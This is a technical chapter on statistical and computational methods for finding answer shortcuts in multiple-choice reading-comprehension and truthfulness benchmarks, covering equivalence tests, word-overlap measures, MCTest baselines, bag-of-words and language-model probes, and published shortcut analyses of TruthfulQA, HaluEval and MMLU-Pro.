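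An equivalence test checks whether the score is close enough to chance. The builder first chooses a margin, the largest acceptable excess over chance. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) explains the standard method, two one-sided tests, for claims that a compressed model is as good as the original. One test must reject the possibility that the true difference is above the margin, and the other that it is below the negative of the margin. With each test at the 5% level, both reject when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between those two limits.

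If the Belebele team had decided beforehand to tolerate a solvable share of up to 5%, the margin would have been 3.75 points of accuracy, and the 90% interval around the score would have had to lie between 21.25% and 28.75%. The interval around 28% runs from 25.5% to 30.5%, so the dataset would have failed. With a tolerance of 10%, the limits would have been 17.5% and 32.5%, and the dataset would have passed. The score would then be both significantly above chance and acceptably close to it, which is possible because a shortcut can be real but too small to matter.

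Researchers have to choose the margin before they see the interval, because anyone who had seen the interval in this example could choose 10% and declare success. The right margin depends on how people will use the benchmark. A 5% share might be harmless when comparing models that score 40% and 80%, but not when the leading models are two points apart.

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports the tightest margin that its data support instead of choosing one. It does this because, with more than 11,000 paired trials, an effect far too small to matter could still differ significantly from chance. For Belebele, the tightest margin would be a solvable share of about 7.3%, and readers can decide whether that is small enough.

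Equivalence tests need many items too. If the true accuracy is exactly 25%, a one-sided test needs about 825 items for an 80% chance of showing that the solvable share is below 5%. Testing both sides of the margin takes about 1,140. If a small shortcut makes the true share 2%, the one-sided test needs roughly 2,400 items, because it must distinguish 2% from 5%.

Margins fixed in advance still seem to be rare. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model matched its original, and none had one. Piercy and colleagues set a two-point margin before checking whether shuffling the options or replacing their letters with digits changed a model's score. No score moved by more than 1.3 points, and many papers would have reported that as no effect. But only 9 of the 18 confidence intervals fell inside the margin, so Piercy and colleagues did not claim that the changes made no difference.

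## Comparing the wording of right and wrong answers

The easiest check needs no trained model. A program counts the words that each option shares with the passage, the question or the other options, and the benchmark's builder compares the counts for right and wrong answers. Several small choices about how the program counts words can change the result.

### Counting shared words

A program must first tokenise each text, or split it into units, usually lower-case words without punctuation. Many programs then drop stop words, very common words such as "the" and "who" that carry little content. Some also apply stemming, which cuts off endings so that "treated" and "treating" both become "treat".

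The simplest measure is the share of an option's n-grams that also occur in the other text:

overlapₙ(*o*, *T*) = (number of n-grams in *o* that occur in *T*) / (number of n-grams in *o*).

*Complex Question Answering* (2014) uses a formula of this kind, with runs of one to four words, to compare sentences with a query. Dividing by the option's length matters because a long option has more chances to share a word. *Decoding Open-Ended Information Seeking Goals from Eye Movements in Reading* (2025) measures the overlap between questions and passages relative to question length, passage length, and a combination of the two. Passage length is a poor choice for comparing options because it is the same for all four, so it does not offset the advantage of a long one. Dividing by the option's length also has a weakness, because a one-word option can score only 0% or 100%.

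Another measure is the longest common subsequence, the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. It detects lightly edited quotations. In the example item about James Lind, option B repeats the passage's third sentence except for the word "two". The longest unbroken run it shares with the passage is eight words, but the longest common subsequence is all nine words of the option.

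The table gives the counts for the four options, calculated without stemming. The options were that salted meat prevented the disease (A), that the men who ate oranges and lemons recovered fastest (B, the correct answer), that fresh air helped most patients (C), and that rest worked better than medicine (D).

| Measure | A | B (key) | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words shared with the passage | 1 of 5 | 9 of 9 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
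| The same without stop words | 0 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Two-word runs | 0 of 4 | 7 of 8 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Three-word runs | 0 of 3 | 6 of 7 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Four-word runs | 0 of 2 | 5 of 6 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Longest common subsequence with the passage | 1 | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Words shared with the question | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Words shared with any other option | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

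Every measure of overlap with the passage selects B, so the choice of measure hardly matters here. It matters much more for overlap among the options. Of the five simple rules that Piercy and colleagues tried, one chooses the option most similar to the others and another chooses the least similar. Both measure similarity with the Jaccard index, the number of n-grams two options share divided by the number that occur in either. Counting single words, A and B share only "the" out of 13 different words, so they score 1/13, and every other pair scores 0. The rule that prefers the most similar option therefore ties between A and B and earns half a point. If the program drops stop words first, it removes the shared "the", so all four options tie and the rule earns a quarter of a point. A builder could not identify this cause from the scores alone.

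### The baselines of MCTest

Counting words over the whole passage ignores where they occur. *MCTest* (Richardson, Burges and Renshaw, 2013) used two algorithms that take position into account. Its dataset is a set of short children's stories written by online workers, with four questions per story. It has two parts, MC160 and MC500, named after the number of stories in each.

The sliding-window algorithm looks for the stretch of the passage that best matches the question and an option together. It gives each word *w* the weight

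IC(*w*) = log(1 + 1/*C*(*w*)),

where *C*(*w*) is the number of times the word occurs in the passage, so rare words count for more. For each option, the program then takes four steps:

1. Combine the different words of the question and the option into one set, *S*.
2. Move a window along the passage one word at a time. The window is as many words long as *S* has members.
3. At each position, add up the weights of the words in the window that belong to *S*.
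4. Keep the highest total as the option's score.

For option B of the Lind item, *S* has 16 words. The best window covers the sentence about oranges and lemons and scores 5.55, using natural logarithms. Option A scores 1.67 by matching "the", "Lind" and "scurvy" in the first sentence. Options C and D each score 1.39 by matching only "Lind" and "scurvy". The algorithm therefore chooses B.

The distance algorithm measures how far the option's words are from the question's words:

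1. List the question words and the option words that occur in the passage. Leave out stop words, and leave out option words that are also in the question.
2. For each listed question word, count the steps to the nearest listed option word.
3. Average these distances and divide by the length of the passage minus one.
4. If either list is empty, use 1 instead.

"Lind" is 22 steps from "men", the nearest word of option B, and "scurvy" is 16 steps away. Dividing the average, 19, by 50 gives B a distance of 0.38. The other options share no words with the passage except perhaps stop words, so they get a distance of 1. The combined baseline subtracts the distance from the window score, giving B 5.17, A 0.67, and C and D 0.39 each.

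The published paper wrongly described step 3 as taking the smallest distance instead of the average. The dataset's website, *Machine Comprehension Test (MCTest)*, corrects this and gives new accuracies. These were also calculated by using a tuned weight to combine the two scores and giving partial credit for ties instead of breaking them at random.

| Test set | Window alone, paper | Window and distance, paper | Window alone, website | Window and distance, website |
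|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC160 (240 questions) | 55.8% | 66.3% | 58.3% | 68.0% |
| MC500 (600 questions) | 51.5% | 56.7% | 54.3% | 59.9% |

The window score contains no distances, so its rise of two to three points apparently came from the treatment of ties.

Correcting the final accuracies for guessing among four options gives solvable shares of about 57% and 47%. Bandarkar and colleagues' logistic regression reached only 44% accuracy on MCTest, so a benchmark builder who relied on a similar classifier would have missed much of what word matching can do. The classifier probably did worse because it has to learn which words go with correct answers, while the MCTest baselines compare each option directly with the passage.

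Richardson and colleagues had tried to prevent this by asking writers to make at least two of the four questions about each story depend on several sentences. On the MC160 test set, the combined baseline scored 57.8% on those questions and 75.9% on the rest. On MC500 the gap almost disappeared, at 56.1% and 57.4%. The writers themselves marked which questions needed several sentences, and the correct answer to a question marked this way may still match the wording of one of those sentences.

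Word matching can also score higher than these baselines. Smith, Greco and colleagues (2015), in *A Strong Lexical Matching Method for the Machine Comprehension Test*, added up the scores from windows of every length from 2 to 30 words. With stemming and a few rules for different kinds of question, their method reached 72.2% on MC160 and 62.7% on MC500. Stemming alone added 2.0 points on the MC160 development data but only 0.5 on MC500.

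### Two heuristics on twelve datasets

Word overlap between the question and the passage can also help a solver find the sentence that contains the answer. In *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?*, Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2018) studied this heuristic and one other in 12 reading-comprehension datasets, five of them multiple-choice. For each question, they picked the passage sentence that shared the most words with it, after stemming and dropping stop words, and checked whether that sentence contained the answer. To study the other heuristic, they gave a neural reading system only the first one, two or four words of each question. Those words are enough to answer a "when" question if the passage contains only one date.

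In SQuAD, a dataset whose answers are word-for-word extracts from Wikipedia passages, 76% of the answers were in the sentence most similar to the question. The system's F1 score was 80.6 on those questions and 66.4 on the rest. The results were different for the multiple-choice datasets.

| Dataset | Chance | Whole question | First two words | Answer in most similar sentence | Answer elsewhere | "Hard" items |
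|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCTest | 25% | 34.3% | 33.9% | 33.1% | 34.9% | 4.3% |
| RACE (English exams) | 25% | 42.7% | 37.7% | 40.8% | 43.3% | 23.5% |
| MCScript (everyday activities) | 50% | 75.5% | 71.1% | 74.0% | 75.8% | 28.7% |
| ARC Easy (science exams) | 25% | 43.9% | 37.0% | 47.5% | 40.4% | 20.6% |
| ARC Challenge (science exams) | 25% | 30.1% | 29.0% | 31.6% | 29.4% | 15.6% |

Systems given only two words of the question scored almost as well on MCTest as those given the whole question, and came close on MCScript and ARC Challenge. Sugawara and colleagues inferred that, in the questions the systems solved, the wrong answers appear in the passage less often than the correct ones, or not at all. This is plausible, but they did not count the overlap directly, which would have settled it.

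The position of the answer made little difference on the first three datasets. This is weak evidence that their questions are hard to answer by word matching, because the system was poor and may have missed a shortcut that was there. It scored 34.3% on MCTest, where Richardson and colleagues' simple baseline gets about 62% on the same mix of MC160 and MC500 questions.

The last column has the largest differences and is the easiest to misread, because the definition of a hard item produces part of the gap. Sugawara and colleagues called an item hard if its answer was outside the most similar sentence and the system got it wrong from the question's first two words. Their figures imply an accuracy of about 84% on the remaining "easy" items for MCTest and 70% for RACE. A system that ignored everything after the second word would score 0% on the hard items, whatever those items were like. Scores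 below chance, such as 4.3% on MCTest, are a sign of this selection. Sugawara and colleagues warned against simply removing the easy items, which could introduce new biases.

They also examined 30 easy and 30 hard items from each dataset by hand. Matching words was enough to answer 57% of the valid easy MCTest items and 47% of the valid hard ones. The Lind item shows how word matching can still solve a hard item. Its question shares "Lind" and "scurvy" with the first sentence and nothing with the third, so the sentence most similar to the question does not contain the key, but the key is an almost exact copy of another sentence.

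Lai and colleagues built items with a matching shortcut by keeping only questions that shared at least 75% of their non-stop words with the answer sentence. For paraphrase items, they allowed at most 25%. In a sample checked by hand, which also included their question-word items, the intended shortcut worked on 36 of 40. *A Framework for Evaluation of Machine Reading Comprehension Gold Standards* (2020) trained a logistic regression on five features, including the longest run of words that a sentence shares with the question. The regression could partly identify the sentences needed for an answer, even in data whose builders had added misleading documents with high overlap.

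### Testing whether keys differ from distractors

After measuring overlap for every option, a builder has to decide whether keys and distractors differ. A pooled t-test puts all the keys in one group and all the distractors in another. This ignores the fact that a solver compares options within one item. A paired test first calculates, for each item *i*,

*d*ᵢ = (overlap of the key) − (average overlap of its distractors),

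and then tests whether the average of *d* differs from zero, using *t* = mean(*d*)/(*s*/√*n*), where *s* is the standard deviation of *d* and *n* the number of items.

The choice can reverse the verdict. Suppose a dataset has 400 four-option items. Overlap varies widely between items, with a standard deviation of 0.30, because some questions ask for a name from the passage and others for a paraphrase. Within an item, the options vary by only 0.10, and keys average 0.03 more than distractors. The pooled test has a standard error of

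√((0.30² + 0.10²)(1/400 + 1/1,200)) = 0.018,

so *t* is 1.6 and *p* about 0.10. Most builders would conclude that there was no problem. The paired test removes the variation between items. Its standard error is √(0.10² × 4/3)/√400 = 0.0058, so *t* is 5.2 and *p* is below one in a million. If the variation follows a normal curve, a solver that always chose the option with the highest overlap would score about 33%.

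Bandarkar and colleagues do not say which kind of t-test gave their *p* of 0.81. If it was pooled, it could have missed a difference like this one.

A clear difference in wording between right and wrong answers does not guarantee a usable rule for choosing between them either. In *QuALITY* (2021), a benchmark of four-option questions about long articles, right answers are more likely than wrong ones to have all their words in the article. But a rule based on overlap scores only 26.6%. Most ordinary words occur somewhere in a long article, so several options for the same question may overlap with it completely.

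*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* reports a similar comparison for 11,990 questions from Ukrainian judges' exams, which have no passages. A search of 280,059 editions of Ukrainian legislation for the opening words of each option found 58.0% of the keys and 43.8% of the distractors. In 19.6% of the questions, it found exactly one of the four options, and that option was the key 65.1% of the time. Choosing the only option found therefore answers 12.8% of all the questions correctly, which the paper calls below chance.

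That figure counts every undecided question as wrong. A solver that guessed on the undecided 80.4% would gain 20.1 points and score about 33%, which is better than any of the length or position rules in the paper. So the search is a more useful shortcut than the paper suggests, although the paper's small tests of two language models found no clear sign that the models did better on keys copied from the law.

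These cases are a reason to measure the rule's accuracy as well as test the averages. Accuracy can be compared directly with chance and the other baselines, and it shows how much a solver could gain by using the rule.

Most builders also measure many features at once, which leads to false alarms. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. For the 22 comparisons possible with Belebele's features, the threshold would fall from 0.05 to 0.0023. That is stricter than necessary when the features are related, as one-word and two-word overlap are. A permutation test can account for this. In each item, a program picks a random option to treat as the correct answer. It then recalculates all the differences and records the largest *t*. After thousands of repetitions, it compares the largest *t* from the real answers with the recorded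 values.

These corrections make dataset builders less likely to discard good items because of chance differences. They also make real shortcuts harder to detect, which gives builders who want to call their dataset clean an incentive to use them. Corrected tests are a sensible way to find features that need attention, but passing them is poor evidence that the dataset has no shortcuts.

### Questions about what the passage leaves out

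Even a paired test can show no difference when overlap is a strong cue, because opposite effects can cancel out. In ordinary questions, the right answer usually shares more words with the passage than the distractors do. But when a question asks which option the passage does not mention, the distractors have to be in the passage, and the right answer is often the only option that shares no words with it.

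Belebele has a question of this kind about the same insect passage as the wing-folding item. The correct answer is the option that the passage does not mention as affected by an insect's ability to fly. The options are "Reproduction", "Life span", "Food gathering" and "Efficiency", and the key is "Life span". "Food" occurs in the passage, and stemming matches "Efficiency" with "efficiently". A solver that chooses the option with the least overlap is therefore left with "Reproduction" and "Life span". Deciding between them requires the knowledge that finding mates has to do with reproduction.

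Suppose a dataset has 800 ordinary items and 200 of this kind, with the following average overlaps.

| Items | Keys | Distractors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 ordinary | 0.60 | 0.40 | +0.20 |
| 200 "not mentioned" | 0.00 | 0.80 | −0.80 |
| All 1,000 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.00 |

Neither the pooled nor the paired t-test can detect a difference, because the averages are identical. But if the option with the most overlap is the key in 45% of the ordinary items, and the option with the least overlap is the key in 90% of the others, a solver could choose the least overlap when the question contains "not" and the most overlap otherwise. It would score 0.8 × 45% + 0.2 × 90% = 54%. Always choosing the most overlap would score 36%, so even this simpler rule would have revealed a problem that both tests missed.

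On MCTest, Smith and colleagues' program reversed the score of each word when the main verb of a question was negated, as in "What did James not eat for dinner?", so that more overlap counted against an option. This added 0.75 points to accuracy on the MC160 development data and 0.36 on MC500. The gains were small partly because such questions are rare, with 15 in one test set and 29 in the other. Even with an additional system for judging whether the story implied an answer, accuracy on negated questions was only 53% and 34%, compared with 74% and 66% overall.

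A builder can avoid the cancellation by separating negated questions from the rest before comparing averages. Other splits, such as "who" versus "why" questions, may also be worth making, but each one leaves fewer items per group and adds comparisons.

### Languages other than English

Exact matching works fairly well in English because English words change form little. In Polish, "scurvy" is "szkorbut" in the phrase for sailors ill with scurvy but "szkorbutu" in the phrase for treating it, so a program that compares exact words would find no match. Lemmatisation solves this by replacing each word with its dictionary form, and *PolQA* (2022), a Polish question-answering dataset, reports overlap both before and after that step. A benchmark builder who skips it will underestimate overlap, possibly by different amounts for keys and distractors. If the keys copy whole phrases, their word endings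 will still match, but distractors that reuse single words in new sentences will often have different endings and be missed.

In languages written without spaces between words, such as Chinese and Thai, measuring word overlap requires either a segmenter, which guesses where words begin and end, or a count of shared characters. If a segmenter treats 柠檬汁 ("lemon juice") as one word, it won't match 柠檬 ("lemon"). Counting single characters recovers this match but creates false ones. For example, 水果 ("fruit") and 水手 ("sailor") share the character for water, so an option about fruit would seem to overlap with any passage about sailors. Counting pairs of adjacent characters still matches "lemon" with "lemon juice" but no longer matches "fruit" with "sailor".

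Because of these differences, 40% overlap in one language can't be compared directly with 40% in another. It is safer to compare the gap between keys and distractors within each language, and safer still to compare the accuracy of an overlap rule. Builders need to run the rule on each translation, because translating can add or remove matches, as it did in the Portuguese insect item.

### When overlap is legitimate

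High overlap between the right answer and the passage is not a fault in itself, because the wrong answers may overlap just as much. One MCTest question asks for the name of a turtle that keeps getting into trouble, and the options are "Fries", "Pudding", "James" and "Jane". The right answer has to come from the story word for word because it is a name. But the other three words are in the story too, so checking which options appear there does not identify the right one.

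How many words a correct answer naturally shares with its passage also depends on the task. *Nash Equilibrium Text* (2026) compares three datasets with written answers instead of options. In PubMedQA, which uses abstracts of medical papers, 52.0% of the reference answers share less than half of their content words with the text, compared with 0.3% in ClapNQ and 0.6% in CoQA. Overlap also depends on how passages are paired with questions. In *PolQA*, questions shared 35.6% of their dictionary forms with the matching passage when annotators found the passages by hand, and 51.5% when a search method based on word matching suggested candidates. Setting the same maximum overlap for all datasets would therefore exclude good questions from some of them.

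A more useful test is whether someone who did not know the language could pick the correct answer by comparing strings of letters. They could for the Lind item, which is a serious fault in a benchmark of language comprehension, even if the builders regard finding a stated fact as part of reading.

An item can quote its passage heavily and still pass this test. *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Difficult?* (Sugawara, Nangia and colleagues, 2022) includes a question about who was invited to a surprise party and by whom. One wrong option says that Tony invited his friends and their parents, while the correct answer says that Tony's parents invited his friends and their parents. If the program treats "Tony's" as "Tony", the two options contain the same set of words, so overlap with the passage cannot separate them unless repeated words count twice. A reader has to work out who did the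 inviting.

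## Training a weak classifier to find the answer

A trained classifier can find cues that a count of shared words would miss, because it learns from many right and wrong options which words tend to appear in the right answer. Researchers call such a model a probe when they train it to find shortcuts in a dataset rather than to perform the task well. Many probes are deliberately weak, because if a classifier that cannot understand a sentence still beats chance by a wide margin, many of the items must be solvable without understanding.

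### How a bag-of-words probe chooses

The simplest probe applies logistic regression to bags of words. Building one takes four steps:

1. Split each training item into its options, and label every key 1 and every distractor 0.
2. List the words in the training options, and turn each option into a row of counts, one for each word on the list.
3. Fit a logistic regression, which learns a weight for each word.
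4. For a new item, add up the weights of the words in each option and choose the option with the highest total.

The regression converts each total into an estimated probability *p* that the option is the key:

*z* = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …, and *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)).

Here *x*ⱼ is the number of times word *j* occurs in the option, *w*ⱼ is its weight, and *b* is a constant. If the words carried no information, every weight would be zero. With four options per item, *b* would then be about −1.1, which gives *p* = 0.25.

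Suppose training starts from that point, and the word "and" occurs once in each of 100 training options, 40 of which are keys. The model predicts only 25 keys among them, so training raises the weight of "and". The same comparison is made for every word, and the process repeats until the predictions roughly match the labels. A penalty on large weights limits the weights of rare words. Without it, the weight of a word that occurred only once, in a key, would keep growing, although one occurrence is little evidence of a pattern.

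The item about James Lind shows how the finished probe works. Suppose training on other items produced weights of 0.6 for "and", 0.4 for "who", 0.3 for "most", 0.2 for "better", 0.1 for "the", −0.3 for "than" and −0.4 for "prevented". The other words in the options have no weight, perhaps because they never appeared in those items.

| Option | Weights that apply | *z* | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Salted meat prevented the disease. | −0.4 + 0.1 | −1.4 | 0.20 |
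| B. The men who ate oranges and lemons recovered fastest. | 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.50 |
| C. Fresh air helped most patients. | 0.3 | −0.8 | 0.31 |
| D. Rest worked better than medicine. | 0.2 − 0.3 | −1.2 | 0.23 |

The probe chooses B, the correct answer, without using the passage or the question. The four probabilities add up to more than 1 because the probe scores each option separately, but only their order matters. B gets the highest probability because it is a long sentence with room for "who" and "and". The probe can therefore pick up length from word counts, even though it has no length feature.

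Giving this probe the words of the passage and question would not help. Those words are the same for all four options of an item, so they add the same amount to each option's total and don't change the ranking. If the Belebele classifier that scored 0.28 had this form, it was in effect an options-only test, even if its input included the passage and question.

### Judging one option or choosing between several

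A probe can judge each option separately or choose among an item's options, and the two methods give different accuracies. *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style* (Schwartz, Sap and colleagues, 2017) reports both accuracies for Story Cloze, where the task is to choose between two endings to a four-sentence story. Its logistic regression used the length of an ending, sequences of one to five words and sequences of four characters. The word sequences had parts of speech in place of nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, so that the probe would learn style more than subject matter.

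The probe classified 64.5% of the endings correctly when it judged each one alone, and 72.4% of the time it picked the right ending when it compared the two for a story. Some increase is expected, because a comparison needs no fixed cut-off between right and wrong. If the scores followed normal curves and the two endings were unrelated, 64.5% on single endings would correspond to about 70% on pairs. The rest of the increase may be luck, or it may have arisen because one person wrote both endings to each story, so the writer's habits cancelled out in the comparison.

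The people who built Story Cloze had one author write each pair to rule out differences of style between authors, and they tried nine baselines, all of which scored near chance. A fairly simple trained classifier found a cue that those baselines missed, so the failure of a set of rules is weak evidence that a dataset has no such cues.

For items with more than two options, accuracy at classifying individual options can be misleading. With four options, a classifier that labels every option "incorrect" is 75% accurate. Many researchers therefore report the AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random correct option above a random incorrect one. Chance performance is an AUC of 0.5, regardless of the number of incorrect options.

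### What a bag of words leaves out

Because the probe ignores word order, it gives "The navy ignored Lind" and "Lind ignored the navy" the same score. Adding pairs of adjacent words as features restores some of the order, but the probe then has to learn many more weights from the same items.

A sum of separate weights also cannot represent a cue whose meaning depends on another word. For example, it cannot favour overlap with the passage in ordinary questions and penalise it in questions with "not", unless the builder adds a feature that combines overlap with the presence of "not".

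The probe also cannot detect most relations among the options. Length is an exception because a positive weight on the number of words always favors the longest option. But the probe cannot identify the option that is unlike the others unless it receives a feature such as the number of words each option shares with the rest.

This blind spot would have mattered for TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that many people answer with a misconception. In its original multiple-choice version, each question had one right answer and several wrong ones, some of which paraphrased each other. One question about the song "Puff the Magic Dragon" listed smoking weed and smoking marijuana as separate answers. Since only one option can be correct, a test-taker can rule out both. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025), a post by Alex Turner on work with Mark Kurzeja, combined this trick with choosing the odd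 one out. On the 256 questions Turner examined, the combination could in theory reach 79.6% accuracy without seeing the question, a figure he later called a slight overestimate. A language model applying the two tricks reached 66.6%, while guessing would give 22.4%.

The benchmark's creators responded with a version that has one right and one wrong answer per question. In *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, Lin, Chua and Evans (2025) argue that models had not made much use of the old shortcut. They reason that capable models should have done better on the old version if its extra options had been giving away the answer, but nearly all models scored higher on the new one. This is weak evidence, because guessing scores 50% on the new version, more than twice its score on the old. A model that gained something from the shortcut could therefore still have scored higher after the change.

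### Keeping related items together

A probe can memorise its training items, so its accuracy on them is not very informative. Cross-validation avoids this problem without a separate dataset. In five-fold cross-validation, a builder divides the items into five parts, or folds, trains the probe on four of them and tests it on the fifth. The builder repeats this five times, holding out a different fold each time, so that every item is tested once on a probe that was not trained on it.

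Items with the same passage have to stay in the same fold, so Belebele should be split by passage rather than by question. Suppose a second question about the Lind passage asks what the navy eventually issued, and the key is "lemon juice". If the program reduces "lemons" to "lemon", a probe trained on the first question will have learned from option B that "lemon" is a good sign. It will then do better on the second question without having found a pattern that would help with a new passage.

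The options of a single question also have to stay in the same fold, but splitting them can have the opposite effect and hide a real shortcut. One TruthfulQA question is about what happens if you eat watermelon seeds. The true answer is that the watermelon seeds pass through the digestive system, and the false one is that watermelons grow in your stomach. A probe trained on the true answer may learn to favour "watermelon", which would raise the false answer's score in the test fold.

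In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of grouping on VSI-Bench, a set of questions about the size and position of objects in videos. They trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, on features of the questions without the videos. It scored 43.0% when questions were assigned to folds at random and 38.8% when all questions about the same scene were kept in one fold. A baseline that relies on the most frequent answers scores 34.0%, so nearly half of the forest's advantage over that baseline came from questions about scenes that were also in its training data. On CV-Bench, a benchmark of questions about images, grouping by image made almost no difference.

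Information about the answer can also leak through the features. Brown and colleagues considered a feature that records how often the correct answer to a question was also the correct answer for the same pair of objects in the training folds. Calculating it requires knowing the correct answer, so they left it out. To check for such leaks, they suggest shuffling the answers in the test fold and recalculating the features. If any feature changes, it contains information about the answers.

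### Surface features in TruthfulQA and HaluEval

A bag of words gives a builder thousands of weights to interpret. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, used only six features, all of which a program can calculate from an answer without knowing what it means:

- whether the answer opens with a negation
- the number of negation words
- the rate of hedges such as "probably"
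- the number of words
- the average word length
- the share of words that are not repetitions

A logistic regression trained on the new version of TruthfulQA, which has 790 pairs of answers, classified 68.9% of the 1,580 answers correctly, with an AUC of 0.715. Both answers to each question were kept in the same fold. To estimate what chance would produce, the analysis was repeated 10,000 times with the labels "true" and "false" swapped within random pairs. The AUC in these runs averaged 0.497 with a standard deviation of 0.017, so the real AUC was about 13 standard deviations above the average.

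Most of the signal comes from negation. A quarter of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. "No" occurs in 195 true answers and 49 false ones, and "nothing" occurs in 61 true answers and none of the false ones. A test-taker who picked the answer containing "nothing" whenever there was one and guessed on the rest would score 54%. Without the two negation features, the AUC drops to 0.592.

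This effect appears only when the features are removed together. Removing only the opening-negation feature leaves the AUC at 0.714, because the count of negation words still includes the opening one. Someone who removed features one at a time might conclude that opening negations do not matter.

Whether negation is a shortcut here is debatable, because the questions are about misconceptions, and the true answer to a question about a superstition is often that nothing happens. Namjoo and colleagues accept that negation is often appropriate but argue that it should not give away so many answers in a general test of truthfulness. That seems right if the benchmark is used to judge whether a model knows what is true, since a model that denied everything would do well on many of these questions but be useless elsewhere.

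They also tested classifiers on 131 new pairs, written by a language model, in which the false answers were longer and contained negations and hedges, while the true answers were plain statements. The six-feature regression was bound to get every pair wrong, and did, because a program had checked that each pair reversed the usual pattern. The results of nine stronger classifiers are more informative. Each used a language model's internal representation of an answer and was trained on all of TruthfulQA, and five scored below 50% on the reversed pairs. One based on Llama 3.2 3B scored 26.7%. It had apparently learned the benchmark's style better than it had learned to recognise truth, although some of the reversed answers are so contorted that their wording may have contributed.

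Namjoo and colleagues ran the same six features on 13 other datasets, including these five:

| Dataset | Accuracy on single texts | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval QA (true and invented answers) | 94.4% | 0.973 |
| MedHallu (true and invented medical answers) | 74.2% | 0.821 |
| TruthfulQA | 68.9% | 0.715 |
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 55.8% | 0.591 |
| OpenBookQA (science questions) | 75.0% | 0.542 |
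| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 50.2% | 0.509 |

HaluEval QA, which tests whether a model can recognise invented answers, can be solved almost entirely from answer length. Its invented answers average 11.2 words and its true ones 2.3. Without the features for length and regularity of wording, the AUC falls from 0.973 to 0.544. Turner and Kurzeja had already found that a cut-off of 27 characters classifies 93.3% of the answers correctly. HaluBench, a later benchmark, inherited the fault by taking 10,000 of its 14,900 test examples from HaluEval QA, and on those the six features give an AUC of 0.971.

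OpenBookQA has the second-highest accuracy of the six, 75.0%, and the second-lowest AUC. Its questions have four options, so a classifier would get the same accuracy by labelling every option incorrect.

On SNLI, the six features gave an AUC of 0.591, which suggests a mild problem, but Gururangan and colleagues had found a serious one with a word-based classifier. None of the six features could detect a cue such as "sleeping". A low AUC on a short list of features therefore rules out very little, though a high AUC is more useful because it helps the builder identify what to fix.

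### Benchmarks with the same options for every question

Some benchmarks offer the same choices every time, such as "yes" and "no". The options then contain no cues, so a probe has to predict the answer from the rest of the item. Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024), in *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans*, tried this on 19 benchmarks covering tasks such as legal, moral and spatial reasoning. Most of their logistic regressions used single words and pairs of adjacent words, and some used readability measures instead. For each benchmark, they chose the best settings on one part of the data and reported the score on another, so that a lucky result among many attempts would not inflate the score.

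They measured success with Cohen's kappa, which has the same form as the correction for guessing but can also account for some answers being more common than others. Nine of the 19 benchmarks had a kappa above 0.2. SpaceNLI, which tests spatial descriptions, and a set of legal questions about corporate lobbying were above 0.6. With two equally common answers, a kappa of 0.6 means 80% accuracy.

These results are harder to interpret than those of an options-only probe, because the input contained everything essential. If an item asks whether a bill matters to a company, and both texts are about drug prices, their words are legitimate evidence. The probe's success shows that a solver can often answer without using word order or grammar. This is a serious problem for a test of reasoning, but a much smaller one for a test of recognising relevant documents.

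Pacchiardi and colleagues also tested whether language models use the same cues. They compared the accuracy of 44 models on the items that the probe answered correctly and on the rest. Models from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral AI and Writer did somewhat better on the items that the probe had solved. The evidence was moderate, with p-values between 0.05 and 0.1 after correction for multiple comparisons, and they call it inconclusive. Items that a word-counting probe can solve may simply be easier, so a model with the intended ability would also do better on them.

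### Language models as options-only probes

A language model can be a much stronger probe because it takes word order into account and can compare all the options at once. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to pick the correct answer from the options alone. They trained it on a benchmark's training set if there was one and otherwise on a random half of the test set, keeping the other half for testing. The last column of the table shows their results corrected for guessing.

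| Benchmark | Chance | Accuracy from the options alone | Solvable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, two-option version | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| HellaSwag (endings to everyday scenes) | 25% | 87% | 83% |
| GoldenSwag (a cleaned part of HellaSwag) | 25% | 93% | 91% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 10% | 34% | 27% |
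| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% | 46% |

The same model scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro when the researchers prompted it with the options instead of training it. Builders who rely on prompting can therefore miss shortcuts. For example, GoldenSwag is a selection of HellaSwag items on which prompted models do worse without the question, yet the trained classifier scored higher on it than on the original HellaSwag.

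MMLU-Pro was meant to be harder than MMLU, partly because it has ten options instead of four. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the additional wrong options, and the solvable share is nearly twice MMLU's. In one MMLU-Pro question about a change in entropy, nine options are numbers followed by "J/K", and the correct answer is "0" with no unit. In another, about what bacterial cells lack, the correct answer lists six cell components and no other option lists more than three. Chandak and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate the problem, so they do not show how common such questions are.

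The researchers describe their accuracies as lower bounds on the share of items that someone could solve without the question, since a better classifier might find more. The raw accuracies are too high to serve as lower bounds because they include lucky guesses. The shares corrected for guessing are closer to what the researchers mean.

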